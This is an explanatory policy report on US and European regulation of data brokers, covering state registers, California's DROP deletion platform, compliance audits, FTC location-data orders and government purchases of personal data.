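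Brokers are also seeking companies' internal records to sell for AI training. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on brokers who offer companies money for their internal emails, documents, Slack messages and support tickets. The offers WIRED reviewed ranged from $350,000 to $1.8 million. They were sales pitches, and brokers have reason to exaggerate demand. But a support ticket or call transcript can contain a customer's name, address and complaint, and the customer would have no reason to think it might be used to train AI.

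A model can retain facts about people from its training data. In Wen and Li's test, three open-weight models named between 15 and 28 per cent of the interview subjects without searching the web. Those people had publicised themselves, so the models may have learned about them from public pages. If a developer trained a model on brokers' files, the model might also retain facts about people who had published nothing. A deletion request to the broker would not remove those facts from the model. California's register does not show whether any developer has trained a model on brokers' files.

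## Whether data brokers obey state privacy laws

A state data broker law can limit profiling only if it covers the firms that hold the data and those firms comply. States have passed registration laws, deletion laws, and sale bans. Most of the evidence on compliance concerns registration laws, which affect the data least.

### Which firms the laws cover

California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont run registers of data brokers. New Jersey and Connecticut passed registration laws in 2026, and brokers must register with Connecticut from 1 January 2027. Nevada has no register, and its broker law covers only firms whose main business is buying and reselling personal data.

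States disagree about which firms count as data brokers, especially when a firm sells data about its own customers. Suppose a supermarket sells its record of a customer's shopping, and also sells a list of her hobbies that it bought from a marketing company. The definitions that Francis compares would treat these sales differently.

If Ruth lived in Oregon, neither sale would make the supermarket a broker, because the state exempts businesses that collect information about their own past or present customers. Connecticut's exemption depends on a contract between Ruth and the supermarket, which a loyalty scheme probably creates. In California, the supermarket can sell its shopping records without becoming a broker, but selling the hobby list makes it one, because the list did not come from its dealings with her. The Texas law has much the same effect, as will Vermont's from January 2027.

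New Jersey would not count the supermarket as a broker either, but it also requires "data collectors", businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers, to register. No other state's register shows which businesses first sell shopping records like Ruth's to brokers. New Jersey's fee also rises with the number of people whose data a firm sells, from $5,000 for fewer than 100,000 people to $1.5 million for more than 4.5 million. Other states charge between $100 and $6,000. A large broker therefore has much more to gain in New Jersey than elsewhere from not registering, or from undercounting the people whose data it sells, while a supermarket might decide that selling its customers' records is no longer worth the fee.

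All the state laws exempt publicly available information, which helps people-search sites. Connecticut is stricter than the others because it does not treat a profile as public if a firm made it by combining government records. A site that compiled a person's address and relatives from county files could probably claim the exemption in California but not in Connecticut.

Oregon and Connecticut also define a broker by the kind of data it sells, such as names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Connecticut adds any other information that would let a reasonable person identify someone with reasonable certainty, and Oregon has a similar provision. Whether a phone's location trace with no name attached meets that test may depend on the tools the reasonable person has. AI agents like the ones Thees and colleagues tested can identify the people behind some traces, so these definitions may cover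 more data as the tools improve.

| State | Register of brokers | Deletion through one request | Sale ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | Since 1 August 2026 | — |
| Connecticut | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 October 2028 | Precise location |
| Maryland | — | — | Sensitive data |
| New Hampshire | — | — | Children's data |
| New Jersey | Law passed in 2026 | — | Sensitive data |
| Oregon | In force | — | Precise location; data about under-16s |
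| Texas | In force | — | — |
| Vermont | In force | — | — |
| Virginia | — | — | Precise location |

### Sale bans and checks on buyers

The effect of a sale ban depends partly on its wording. New Jersey bars brokers from licensing sensitive data as well as selling it, which stops a broker from renting out access and claiming that it sold nothing. But the legislature did not define "license", so a court may have to decide what the word covers.

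Bans on selling location data affect a minority of firms. About 16 per cent of brokers in California's 2025 register said they collected precise location data. Francis warns that such bans could also stop traffic analysis, emergency response and disaster relief, and suggests that legislators check for these effects and revise the laws if necessary.

There is little public evidence on whether brokers obey the bans, apart from an allegation about sales to police in Maryland. The oldest ban, Maryland's, dates only from 2024. Anyone can look up a broker on a register, but sales between companies leave no public record, so violations will mostly be discovered through investigations or leaks.

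Vermont's new law still allows the sale of brokered data, but from January 2027 anyone who wants the data must identify themselves, state a purpose and certify that they will not use it for anything else. The broker must verify the buyer's identity, review the purpose, and refuse if it has reasonable grounds to think the buyer will break the law or is lying about the purpose. Lead platforms sold health details to Vekaria and colleagues without vetting them. This rule would make such sales illegal in Vermont if the platforms count as brokers there.

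Vermont already prohibits acquiring or using brokered data for stalking, fraud or unlawful discrimination, including in hiring. The new checks give investigators a name and a signed statement. But a stalker can still lie convincingly, and the broker makes money only if it accepts his explanation.

### How DROP deletes a record

California's platform, DROP, began taking requests on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start acting on them seven months later. If Ruth used it, her request would go through these steps:

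1. Ruth proves that she lives in California through a gateway that another state agency runs. DROP learns only that she passed.
2. She enters her name, phone number and email address, some of them for the second time. She can add her phone's advertising identifier and her car's identification number. DROP hashes everything, so state employees cannot read it.
3. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists of hashes for the kinds of identifier it holds.
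4. The broker puts its own records into a standard format and hashes them with the same algorithm. Without this step, a phone number written with hyphens would give a different hash from the same number without them.
5. If two hashes match, the broker deletes the data it holds about Ruth, including inferences drawn from data that came from third parties. It also directs its contractors to delete their copies.
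6. The broker reports one of four results for each request, which are that it deleted the record, opted it out of sale, found it exempt or did not find it. Ruth may wait up to 90 days to see them.
7. The broker keeps just enough data to recognise Ruth, and checks again every 45 days in case it has acquired more about her.

The final step matters because brokers buy new data all the time. Under the rule, the broker always keeps some data about Ruth. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, describes this data as a suppression list, which keeps a broker from collecting or reselling the same person's information.

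A deletion request can fail if the broker cannot match it to its records. The broker in Ruth's case had already linked her email address to her phone, so her request would remove both her purchases and her movements. A company that sells only raw location data may hold her advertising identifier but no email address. If she left the optional box for that identifier empty, the company would find no match, truthfully report that it had no record, and go on selling her visits to the maternity clinic. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) says that extra identifiers raise the chance of a match.

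A broker can also keep some data that it does match, including public records, anything Ruth gave it directly as a customer, and data it reasonably needs for security, fixing faults or meeting a legal obligation. The Delete Act also exempts firms to the extent that certain financial, insurance and credit reporting laws cover them. A broker can keep backup copies until it restores them or uses them commercially. The broker decides which exemptions apply, although it must at least stop selling the data if it cannot resolve a request.

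### Who has signed up, and what ignoring them could cost

More than 500,000 Californians, about 1.3 per cent of the state's roughly 39 million people, had registered by 25 August (MLex, *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026). By 24 November the number had passed 600,000, or about 1.5 per cent (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026).

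Low sign-up limits what DROP can achieve, even if brokers obey the law. If every broker deleted everything it should, the files of more than 98 per cent of Californians would stay on the market. The platform would also do little yet about neighbours' data. If sign-ups were spread evenly, the chance that at least one of Ruth's ten neighbours had registered would be about one in seven. But people who sign up may be at more risk than others, for instance because they are hiding from a former partner, so DROP could prevent more harm than the share of people registered suggests.

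Bloomberg Government reported that CalPrivacy's outreach depended on a one-time allocation of $7.9 million, or about $13 for each person now registered. The agency has to rely on legislators for more funding.

The law sets a penalty of $200 per ignored request for each day of delay. A broker that held records on 50,000 people who have used DROP, a tenth of those registered in August, and ignored all their requests would risk a fine of $10 million a day, or $450 million over one 45-day cycle. A broker that ignored only 50 requests would risk $10,000 a day.

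Those sums are not forecasts. The latest Delete Act decision in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* is dated 27 August, before the mid-September deadline for brokers to process their first batch of deletion requests. None of the listed fines could therefore have been for a missed deletion, so they don't show how much of the maximum the agency would demand for one.

### The first results

Early in October, CalPrivacy reported that at least one broker had deleted information about 99 per cent of DROP users, and that at least 100 brokers had done so for 70 per cent. The agency described these as results from the first three months, but it published them about two months after processing began, when many brokers still had time to report.

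The agency's later figures were higher. In mid-October, it said more than 150 brokers had reported deleting information about a typical user. In late November, it gave an average of more than 200 deletions per user. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026) points out that these two figures do not show a trend, because the first counts brokers for a typical user and the second averages deletions across users.

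The October figure of 150 brokers is less than a quarter of the more than 660 that a request reached. The others may have had no data on the person, claimed an exemption, failed to match her details or not yet reported. Tobin would like the agency to publish how many requests had each result, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

All the figures come from brokers' own reports. Tobin makes this point on the blog of Sirveil, a company that makes a privacy app and could benefit from doubts about DROP, but the regulations support it. A broker that marked a record as deleted but kept it would still add to the total.

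Independent audits may catch brokers that keep records they have marked as deleted. From 1 January 2028, every broker must undergo an audit every three years and give CalPrivacy the report on request. *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers* (Appel, 2026) describes draft rules under which brokers would hire the auditors. The agency began the formal process on 13 November and is taking comments until 6 January 2027. Tobin suggests that auditors compare a sample of records marked as deleted with what the broker still holds, which would directly test the most important claim, that the records were deleted.

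For now, a user who doubts that a broker has complied can ask it for her file, but she has to use the broker's own request form, which DROP was meant to let her avoid.

### The Stanford audit

The best independent evidence on those forms comes from a 2025 study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, who examined all 522 brokers then on California's register. They first looked at the duty of every broker to post on its website how many requests it received in the previous year to delete data, disclose what it collects, disclose what it sells, stop selling data, and limit the use of sensitive data.

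The researchers visited each site in June 2025 and again 45 days after the 1 July deadline. On the second visit, 9 per cent of brokers reported on all five kinds of request, and 45 per cent reported on none. The share reporting on each kind of request rose between the two visits but never exceeded 55 per cent. Stanford's headline, that only 9 per cent of brokers follow California's privacy law, is broader than this finding, which covers only the duty to report on requests.

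The posted numbers were often unreliable as well. For 44 per cent of brokers, the figures covered the wrong year or the researchers could not confirm that they covered the right one. The researchers later compared the figures that 457 brokers had posted with those they had given the state for the same year, and only 27 sets matched exactly.

Next they tested how easily someone could make a request. They ranked the brokers that had posted figures by how many requests each had received, then chose 50 from each quarter of that ranking and 50 from the brokers that had posted no figures. They weighted the results from these 250 to represent all 522 brokers.

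| What the researchers found | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| No way to use at least one of six privacy rights | 43% |
| Several forms asking for the same details | 43% |
| Identity checks for requests that by law need none | 37% |
| Text to search or scroll through before reaching the form | 30% |
| A CAPTCHA puzzle | 21% |
| Demands for sensitive or hard-to-find details | 20% |
| A broken link or dead contact address | 10% |

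Of the brokers studied, 88 per cent offered a way to request deletion and 84 per cent a way to stop sales, though one made the researchers solve eight puzzles in a row to opt out. Brokers more often left out other rights, such as the right to correct a record. Brokers that posted figures said they had fulfilled more than 80 per cent of most kinds of request, which is encouraging, but those figures come only from firms that were willing to report them.

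Among brokers that received few requests, 55 per cent left out at least one right, compared with 18 per cent of busier brokers. Awkward processes may have kept people from making requests, or firms with little demand may never have built proper processes. The researchers say that their comparisons do not establish causes.

The paper lists other limits of its audit. Some brokers may still have been preparing their figures 45 days after the deadline, although they had known about the duty for more than three years. A firm that missed even one of the five counts failed the overall test. Some identity checks that the law forbids may still guard against impostors. The audit also predates DROP, which removes most of these obstacles for people who want their data deleted.

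The researchers explain the 9 per cent by the fact that a broker can be fined for failing to register or delete data, but not for failing to post its figures. If they are right, brokers should obey the deletion rule better, because it carries the heaviest penalty in the Delete Act. The early DROP figures are consistent with this, but they cannot confirm it as long as brokers report the figures themselves.

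CalPrivacy can punish companies for bad request forms under California's general privacy law. In 2026 it fined Ford $375,703 for making people verify their identity before they could opt out of sales, a practice the researchers found at 37 per cent of brokers. Reporters also found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to hide the pages from Google's search results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*).

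### Brokers that stay off the register

The Stanford audit covered only registered firms, which are probably more law-abiding than unregistered ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a comparison of four state registers in which hundreds of brokers appeared in one state but not in others. Some of those gaps are lawful, because definitions differ and a firm may hold no data on a particular state's residents, but nobody knows how many are unlawful.

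CalPrivacy has fined some large companies for failing to register as data brokers. Between November 2025 and August 2026, its board issued Delete Act decisions against nine brokers, including S&P Global, the financial data and credit rating group, and Clarivate Analytics, which sells research information. The agency's case against LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, covered both its failure to register and a charge that it had demanded unnecessary information from people opting out (Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*).

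SalesIntel, a Virginia firm, advertised more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers, according to CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026). It agreed to honour DROP requests and to pay a $36,400 fine for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. At $200 a day, the fine equals 182 days of delay.

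Before August 2026, a broker that cared only about money had little reason to register. A full year unregistered could bring $73,000 in fines, while the registration fee was $6,000 in 2026, so skipping registration saved money unless the chance of being caught was above about 8 per cent. It also spared the broker the cost of handling deletions. Since then, if the regulator finds an unregistered broker, it can also fine the broker for each DROP request it ignored, because the duty to process those requests applies to every broker.

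The number of registered data brokers grew by about a quarter, from 522 in 2025 to more than 660 by October 2026. The fines may have helped, but some of the increase could come from new businesses and from firms better understanding the definition of a data broker.

Registration also has to be accurate to be useful. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that the $200 daily fine applies for as long as a false entry stays on the register, whether the broker lied or made a mistake. Seven firms told EPIC they had wrongly reported foreign sales, and the fine gives firms like these a strong reason to correct their entries. It could also tempt a broker to leave a mistake alone, because a correction draws attention to it.

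### Free speech and federal override

Brokers can challenge privacy laws in court, because American courts often treat the sale of truthful information as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing but let researchers and others have them. The court held, six to three, that the law burdened speech based on its content and speaker. The majority added that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow, well-justified circumstances would be a different case.

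That ruling makes exemptions legally risky. Exempting fraud checks, traffic planning and research from a sale ban protects useful services, but each exemption makes the ban more like the Vermont law that the court struck down. A ban that applies to nearly all buyers is easier to defend on this point, but it does more damage to those services.

Other decisions favour the states. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an FTC order that stopped TransUnion from selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files. The court reasoned that such lists get weaker protection as speech because they concern private matters. In 2004 another appeals court upheld the national do-not-call registry, partly because it blocked calls only to people who had signed up. DROP also applies only to people who sign up, unlike a sale ban.

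New Jersey's Daniel's Law, named after Judge Salas's murdered son, has produced the most direct test of compliance. It lets judges, police officers and child protection investigators demand that businesses stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers. Since 2023 they have been able to assign their claims to third parties, and Francis notes that many class actions followed. Companies that were sued argued that the law violated the First Amendment. A federal judge in New Jersey rejected that argument in November 2024, and the companies appealed.

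Daniel's Law is harder to defend in court than the Delete Act because home addresses are often public. California's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information and lawfully obtained, truthful information on matters of public concern. This exemption lets people-search sites keep selling addresses, but it also helps protect the rest of the Delete Act against legal challenges.

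Congress could override the state privacy laws without a court ruling. In April 2026 House Republicans proposed a privacy bill that would do this and give individuals no right to sue. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that two earlier federal proposals have stalled since 2022 over the same two issues.

The effect on brokers would depend on how much state law the final text overrode and what replaced it. No federal law requires brokers to register with the government or provides a single deletion request like California's DROP. A broad override with no substitute would end DROP and the sale bans, leaving people with narrower federal rules such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act. CalPrivacy lobbied against a federal override.

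## What enforcement against data brokers has changed

The United States has no general federal law on data brokers, so the FTC has pursued them under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Between 2022 and 2024 it brought cases against five companies that sold records of people's movements, and all five have settled. None paid a fine, because the agency generally cannot seek one for a first violation of Section 5. A company that later breaks its order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, so the effect of the cases depends on what the orders forbid.

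### Why selling location data can be unfair

Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. One broker sold data on Ruth Hallam's visits to a maternity clinic. The sale could lead to her losing a job or let a stalker learn where to wait for her. She could not have avoided it, because she had never heard of the broker. An advertiser looking for customers in Sacramento did not need to know about the clinic.

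The FTC can separately charge companies with deception if they mislead people about something that affects their choices. InMarket's shopping apps asked for users' location to award points or remind them what was on their lists. According to the FTC, InMarket didn't tell users that it would also use their location for targeted advertising.

Injury has been the hardest part to establish. In May 2023 a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava because it had not shown that the company's sales created a "significant risk" of concrete harm, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The judge let a rewritten complaint proceed in February 2024. Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, by three former FTC and CFPB officials, concludes from that ruling that an invasion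 of privacy can itself be a substantial injury, even without further harm. It also concludes that the FTC did not have to find a victim of Kochava's own data, because the harm done with similar data showed that injury was likely.

The judge decided only whether the case could continue if the FTC's allegations were true. Kochava settled before trial and the other four companies settled without litigating, so no judge has weighed either side's evidence.

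The commissioners disagreed about how far the theory reaches. In December 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the next month, accepted the charges about selling location data without consent but rejected those about sorting people into sensitive categories. According to Mondaq's *Location, Location, Location*, he argued that the FTC Act does not stop a company from drawing conclusions from data it obtained lawfully. On that reading, a broker with Ruth's consent to hold her location data could infer that she was pregnant and act on it. The former officials at Notice & Comment object that a broker can do harm without selling such a category, by using it to decide which prices or offers she sees.

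### Five sellers of location data

X-Mode collected location data from its own apps, from other companies' apps that included its code, and from other brokers. The FTC alleged that until May 2023 it had no policy for removing sensitive places from the raw data it sold. For a clinical research company, X-Mode identified people around Columbus, Ohio, who had visited certain medical offices and then a pharmacy or infusion centre. Under its 2024 order, X-Mode may not sell or use data about visits to sensitive places. It can still sell other location data if it has records showing that the phone's owner consented.

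InMarket sorted people into nearly 2,000 advertising audiences, including "parents of preschoolers" and "wealthy and not healthy", and kept location records for five years. The 2024 order against InMarket is the only one of the five that bans all sales of precise location data. Much of the profiling based on that data could still continue, because InMarket may use it to target advertisements as long as it does not target people by their visits to sensitive places.

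Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had attached about 1,100 different labels to individuals and encouraged customers to identify people in its data. According to the FTC, it also kept using location records after learning that people had not given informed consent. The FTC's order bans Gravy from selling or using sensitive location data, except for limited national security and law enforcement purposes. The order cannot recover data that has already been stolen, and Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* notes that reports of hackers breaching the company emerged days before the order became final in January 2025.

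Mobilewalla, the broker that harvested data from advertising auctions, collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations in two and a half years. Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, who then formed the commission's majority, cited a client that used Mobilewalla's data to draw virtual boundaries around the homes of people connected with a private lawsuit and trace where they had been over the previous two years. Besides limiting the use of auction data, the order stops Mobilewalla from selling or using data on visits to sensitive places. The company said the settlement would let it keep providing insights to businesses, according to AdExchanger's *Reflecting On The FTC’s Latest Settlements With Sellers Of Sensitive Location Data*.

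Kochava, the first company the FTC sued, took the longest to settle. The agency alleged that Kochava sold data from hundreds of millions of devices that buyers could use to follow people to clinics and places of worship. In mid-2023, during the lawsuit, Kochava's subsidiary Collective Data Solutions took over its data marketplace. The May 2026 settlement will bind both companies once the judge signs it.

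### What counts as a sensitive place

The orders do not cover location data that shows only a general area, such as a zip code or a census block with a radius of at least 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). A circle of that size covers about one square kilometre. A broker could therefore sell a record showing that Ruth's phone was somewhere in the circle around her clinic, but not that it was at the clinic. The circle would contain hundreds of possible destinations in central Sacramento, but in a small town the clinic might be the only one that explains two visits on Tuesday mornings.

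For more precise data, each order lists categories of sensitive places, such as medical facilities and religious organisations. The company then draws up its own list of addresses, and the ban covers only those addresses. If a building contains both a clinic and a gym, the company may record a visit as one to the gym. Neither X-Mode's order nor Kochava's sets how close to a clinic a phone must be before a visit counts.

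Deleting visits from location data can also leave a trace. Suppose a broker deletes every point within 100 metres of Ruth's clinic. Her phone's record then stops two streets away at 9.05 on a Tuesday and resumes at 9.50, and the same gap appears two weeks later. Few people would check millions of records for such gaps, but a buyer could have a language model list the medical offices near each one. Nobody has published a test of how often this would identify the right office.

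### How the Kochava settlement is narrower

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against X-Mode and its *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) against Kochava share much of their wording, so their differences are easy to see.

| Term | X-Mode, 2024 | Kochava, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive places | Medical, religious, schools and childcare, shelters, prisons, union offices, ethnic associations | Medical, religious, schools and childcare, shelters, military and federal law enforcement sites |
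| The company's own use of visits to those places | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Allowed if it has confirmed consent |
| Buyers who try to work out where a person lives | The company must take steps to prevent it | No such duty |
| Models built on old data | The company must delete them | No such duty |
| Data used for federal national security | Exempt only if collected abroad | Exempt |
| Checks on the list of places | Every six months | Every three months |
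| Time to remove sensitive data | 90 days, or up to 180 | 30 days, or up to 90 |
| Length of the order | 20 years | 10 years |

Kochava's order is stricter about deadlines than Mobilewalla's and adds military sites, but it is weaker on most other points. It drops prisons, union offices, protests and places that mainly serve gay people or ethnic groups, and its wording on shelters no longer mentions refugees or immigrants, as Francis points out. The order still lists schools and childcare, although the former officials at Notice & Comment say it drops both.

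They also criticise the lack of a ban on use. Another clause partly fills this gap by forbidding the companies to use any supplier's location data until they have confirmed that people consented. Its effect depends largely on how carefully the companies check. Mobilewalla, for example, had read the privacy notices of only a few of its suppliers' apps.

The clause about homes may be the more serious omission from the Kochava order. The place where a phone spends the night usually identifies its owner, and X-Mode must forbid its customers by contract from looking for that place. A company that buys Kochava's data can combine the night-time address with public records, much as the AI agents did in the test by Thees and colleagues, and the order doesn't require Kochava to prevent that.

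### Deleting the models

Deleting records does not undo what a model has learned from them, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to also delete what they built from those records.

X-Mode's order is the most explicit. It gave the company 90 days to delete every "data product", meaning any model, algorithm or derived data it had developed even partly from location records collected without express consent. The definition includes inferences and audience lists. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against InMarket covers only audience lists built on such records and does not name models. Gravy had to delete its data products and Mobilewalla its "work product", according to the agency's summaries of those settlements. Kochava only has to remove identifying details from its old records or make them non-sensitive, and can keep anything it has already built.

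EPIC supported the order that InMarket delete its old location records and urged the FTC to keep using the remedy. It also wanted the agency to limit collection to what a service needs, instead of relying on each person's consent.

A deletion order covers only what the company controls. X-Mode had sold data to hundreds of clients, in industries from property to finance. It had to tell those that had received old data in the previous three years that the FTC required the data to be deleted or de-identified, but the order could not compel them to comply. A client that had trained its own model on X-Mode's records could keep using the model. X-Mode confirmed its own deletions in a written statement. The FTC can inspect the company's records, but the order does not require an outside audit.

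### How much of the trade the cases reached

Nobody has published a measurement of how much location data left the market because of these orders. Each company must send the FTC a sworn report after a year. The report may show whether the company complied, but not whether other companies still sell records from the same phones.

The number of sellers suggests that the FTC's orders had a limited direct effect. About 84 of the brokers on California's 2025 register said they collected precise location. Even if all five of the FTC's targets were among them, the orders would have reached only 6 per cent of these sellers. They probably reached a larger share of the data, since Gravy alone claimed a billion devices. But X-Mode, Gravy and Mobilewalla all bought from other suppliers, so several companies could hold records of the same phone. This doesn't show whether customers moved to those companies.

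The order against X-Mode requires the company to mark its data, for instance by planting false records among the real ones ("seeding" or "salting"). This could help to measure resale, because if a planted record turns up at a firm that never bought from X-Mode, one of X-Mode's customers must have passed it on. X-Mode must stop dealing with customers that break the rules, but it does not have to publish what it finds.

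The cases may also have deterred companies that the FTC never sued. Brokers' lawyers can use the orders to judge what the agency will challenge. After the Kochava settlement, White & Case advised businesses that handle location data to audit their consent procedures and suppliers, though it is unknown how many did. Businesses can also see from the narrower terms of 2026 that the agency now asks for less.

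### Driving records and insurance scores

General Motors collected driving data through OnStar, its connected-car service. A feature called Smart Driver recorded events such as hard braking, speeding and late-night trips, and the FTC alleged that the company logged some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds. The brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk bought the records for their insurance scores.

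General Motors stopped selling drivers' data to both brokers in March 2024, before any regulator acted and within two weeks of a *New York Times* report about drivers whose premiums had jumped. The FTC announced its case in January 2025 and made the order final in January 2026. The company paid the FTC nothing, but the order bans it for five years from passing the data to consumer reporting agencies and requires it, for 20 years, to get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares most data from their cars.

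In May 2026 General Motors agreed to pay California a record $12.75 million over the sale of drivers' names, contact details, locations and driving records. California had a simpler legal route than the FTC because its privacy law lets companies collect only the data they need for a purpose and use it only for that purpose. The state had to prove only that General Motors had gathered the data to run OnStar and then sold it for insurance scoring, not that a sale was likely to injure anybody.

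An employee had told the *Times* that the programme brought in a few million dollars a year. The penalty was therefore probably several times the annual income from the data, though it equalled little more than half an hour of the company's 2024 revenue. Other carmakers earned less from similar sales. Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey reported in 2024 that Verisk had paid Honda about 26 cents a car for data from 97,000 cars, and Hyundai about 61 cents a car for data from 1.7 million. At those prices, bad publicity can easily cost a carmaker more than the sales bring in.

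One large source of driving records has therefore left the market. The orders bound General Motors but not the brokers or insurers, so they did not require any insurer to recalculate a premium. Nobody has reported whether the affected drivers now pay less.

In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data broker subsidiary Arity, in the first lawsuit under any state's comprehensive privacy law. As Francis describes the complaint, Arity paid developers of phone apps to include code that sent it users' movements and driving data. To identify each user, it combined that data with personal details licensed from the same developers, and the companies used the results for insurance. Texas put the number of people affected at more than 45 million.

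In its complaint, Texas also questions whether the records described the right person. It says Arity could attribute a driver's hard braking to a passenger, because a phone moves the same way whether its owner is driving or riding in a taxi. Arity had also not registered as a data broker in Texas, which the state says the law required.

Francis's overview from July 2026 reports no judgment or settlement in the case. A Texas win could matter more than the General Motors orders, because the case would test whether an insurer can avoid the rules on selling data by owning the broker.

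### Sales to foreign buyers

Two newer federal rules apply to brokers whether or not the FTC can prove injury. One, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, bars brokers from making Americans' sensitive data available to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to anyone those countries control. It defines sensitive data more broadly than most state laws do, with 16 categories that include precise location, calendar entries, military status and a person's activity across websites. Francis notes that the last category probably covers much targeted advertising.

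The Justice Department's bulk data rule, finalised in January 2025, adds Cuba and Venezuela and restricts a wider range of transactions. It applies only above certain quantities. For precise location data, that means more than 1,000 devices in a year. It covers records even if the seller has encrypted them or removed the names.

Each rule covers some sales that the other misses. If a broker sells location data from 900 American phones to a company that the Chinese government controls, the sale is too small for the Justice Department's rule to cover, but the 2024 Act forbids it. If the broker sells location data from 50,000 phones to an independent marketing firm in Singapore, the Act does not apply. The Justice Department's rule allows that sale only if the firm agrees by contract not to resell the data to a listed country, and the broker must report any violation that it knows of or suspects.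 A dishonest buyer could still sign the contract and resell the data.

Francis's July 2026 overview lists no penalties under either rule. The FTC warned 13 brokers in February that they had to obey the Act, but it had not brought a case by July. It has leads in the 26 brokers that reported sales or transfers to the four countries and have not told EPIC that their entries were wrong. Those transfers may have been lawful, since a firm can send business information abroad without including data from any sensitive category.

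The maximum penalty under the Act is $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each person's record as a separate violation, an illegal sale of 1,000 people's data could cost a broker $53 million, but no court has yet had to decide how to count violations. Some brokers may have stopped selling to these countries to avoid that risk, though nobody has measured whether they did.

### Europe's case-by-case approach

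European regulators start from a stronger law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, before it collects, sells or infers anything about an identifiable person. Some legal theorists think the brokers' business model is incompatible with it. But the GDPR does not single out data brokers. Gueorguieva and colleagues write that national authorities investigate brokers one at a time, without systematic oversight, because the companies reveal so little about what they do.

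Those investigations have produced some fines. Norway fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021, about €6.5 million, for passing users' locations and other details to advertising companies without valid consent. The Colorado group used data from Grindr to expose a priest. In December 2024 France fined Kaspr €240,000 over a browser extension that sold contact details taken from LinkedIn, including those of users who had chosen to hide them. In May 2025 it fined Solocal Marketing Services €900,000 for using and passing on people's details, many bought from brokers, without valid consent.

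The British regulator tried to change a whole business model and mostly failed. In 2020 it ordered the credit bureau Experian to change how its marketing arm profiled people across the country. A tribunal set aside most of the order in 2023, partly because it thought the regulator had exaggerated the harm of receiving better-targeted marketing, and the regulator lost its appeal in 2024. As in the American cases, the dispute was about injury, even though British law does not require injury for a violation.

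Journalists have since shown that detailed location data on Europeans was still easy to get. In July 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that an American broker had given them 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany as a free sample. They found the broker through a Berlin-based online marketplace and used the data to identify people and follow their daily routines.

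One sample cannot show whether Europeans' data is harder to buy than Americans', or how much more would be on sale without the GDPR. It does show that a law can ban a trade without giving the authorities a way to monitor it. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that some academics want Europe to adopt a register of brokers like California's, which would at least tell regulators which companies to investigate.

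## Government purchases of personal data

The FTC's orders against Gravy Analytics and Kochava both make exceptions for national security. American agencies regularly buy from data brokers, partly to obtain records without the judge's permission they would otherwise need.

If an FBI agent wanted to know where Ruth Hallam was on two Tuesday mornings, the agent would normally need a warrant to make Google or her phone company hand over its record of her movements. A judge grants a warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But the agent could also buy her location data from the broker that collected it through her weather app. Federal agencies maintain that this requires no warrant, so the agent could do it without going to a judge.

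### How location records came to need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967, courts have held that the police carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

Two decisions in the 1970s removed that protection from a great deal of information. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the phone numbers a person dials. In both cases, the court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave nearly everything in Ruth's file unprotected, because an app or a shop held it first.

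*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location. The police had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to, and the court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that these records reveal far more than bank slips do, and that people do not truly share them, because a phone creates them whenever it is on and few people can do without one.

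The Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to search its records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, Google first produced anonymous data on 19 devices, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

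The records came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. The cell-tower records in *Carpenter* were much coarser, placing a phone about 101 times a day within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

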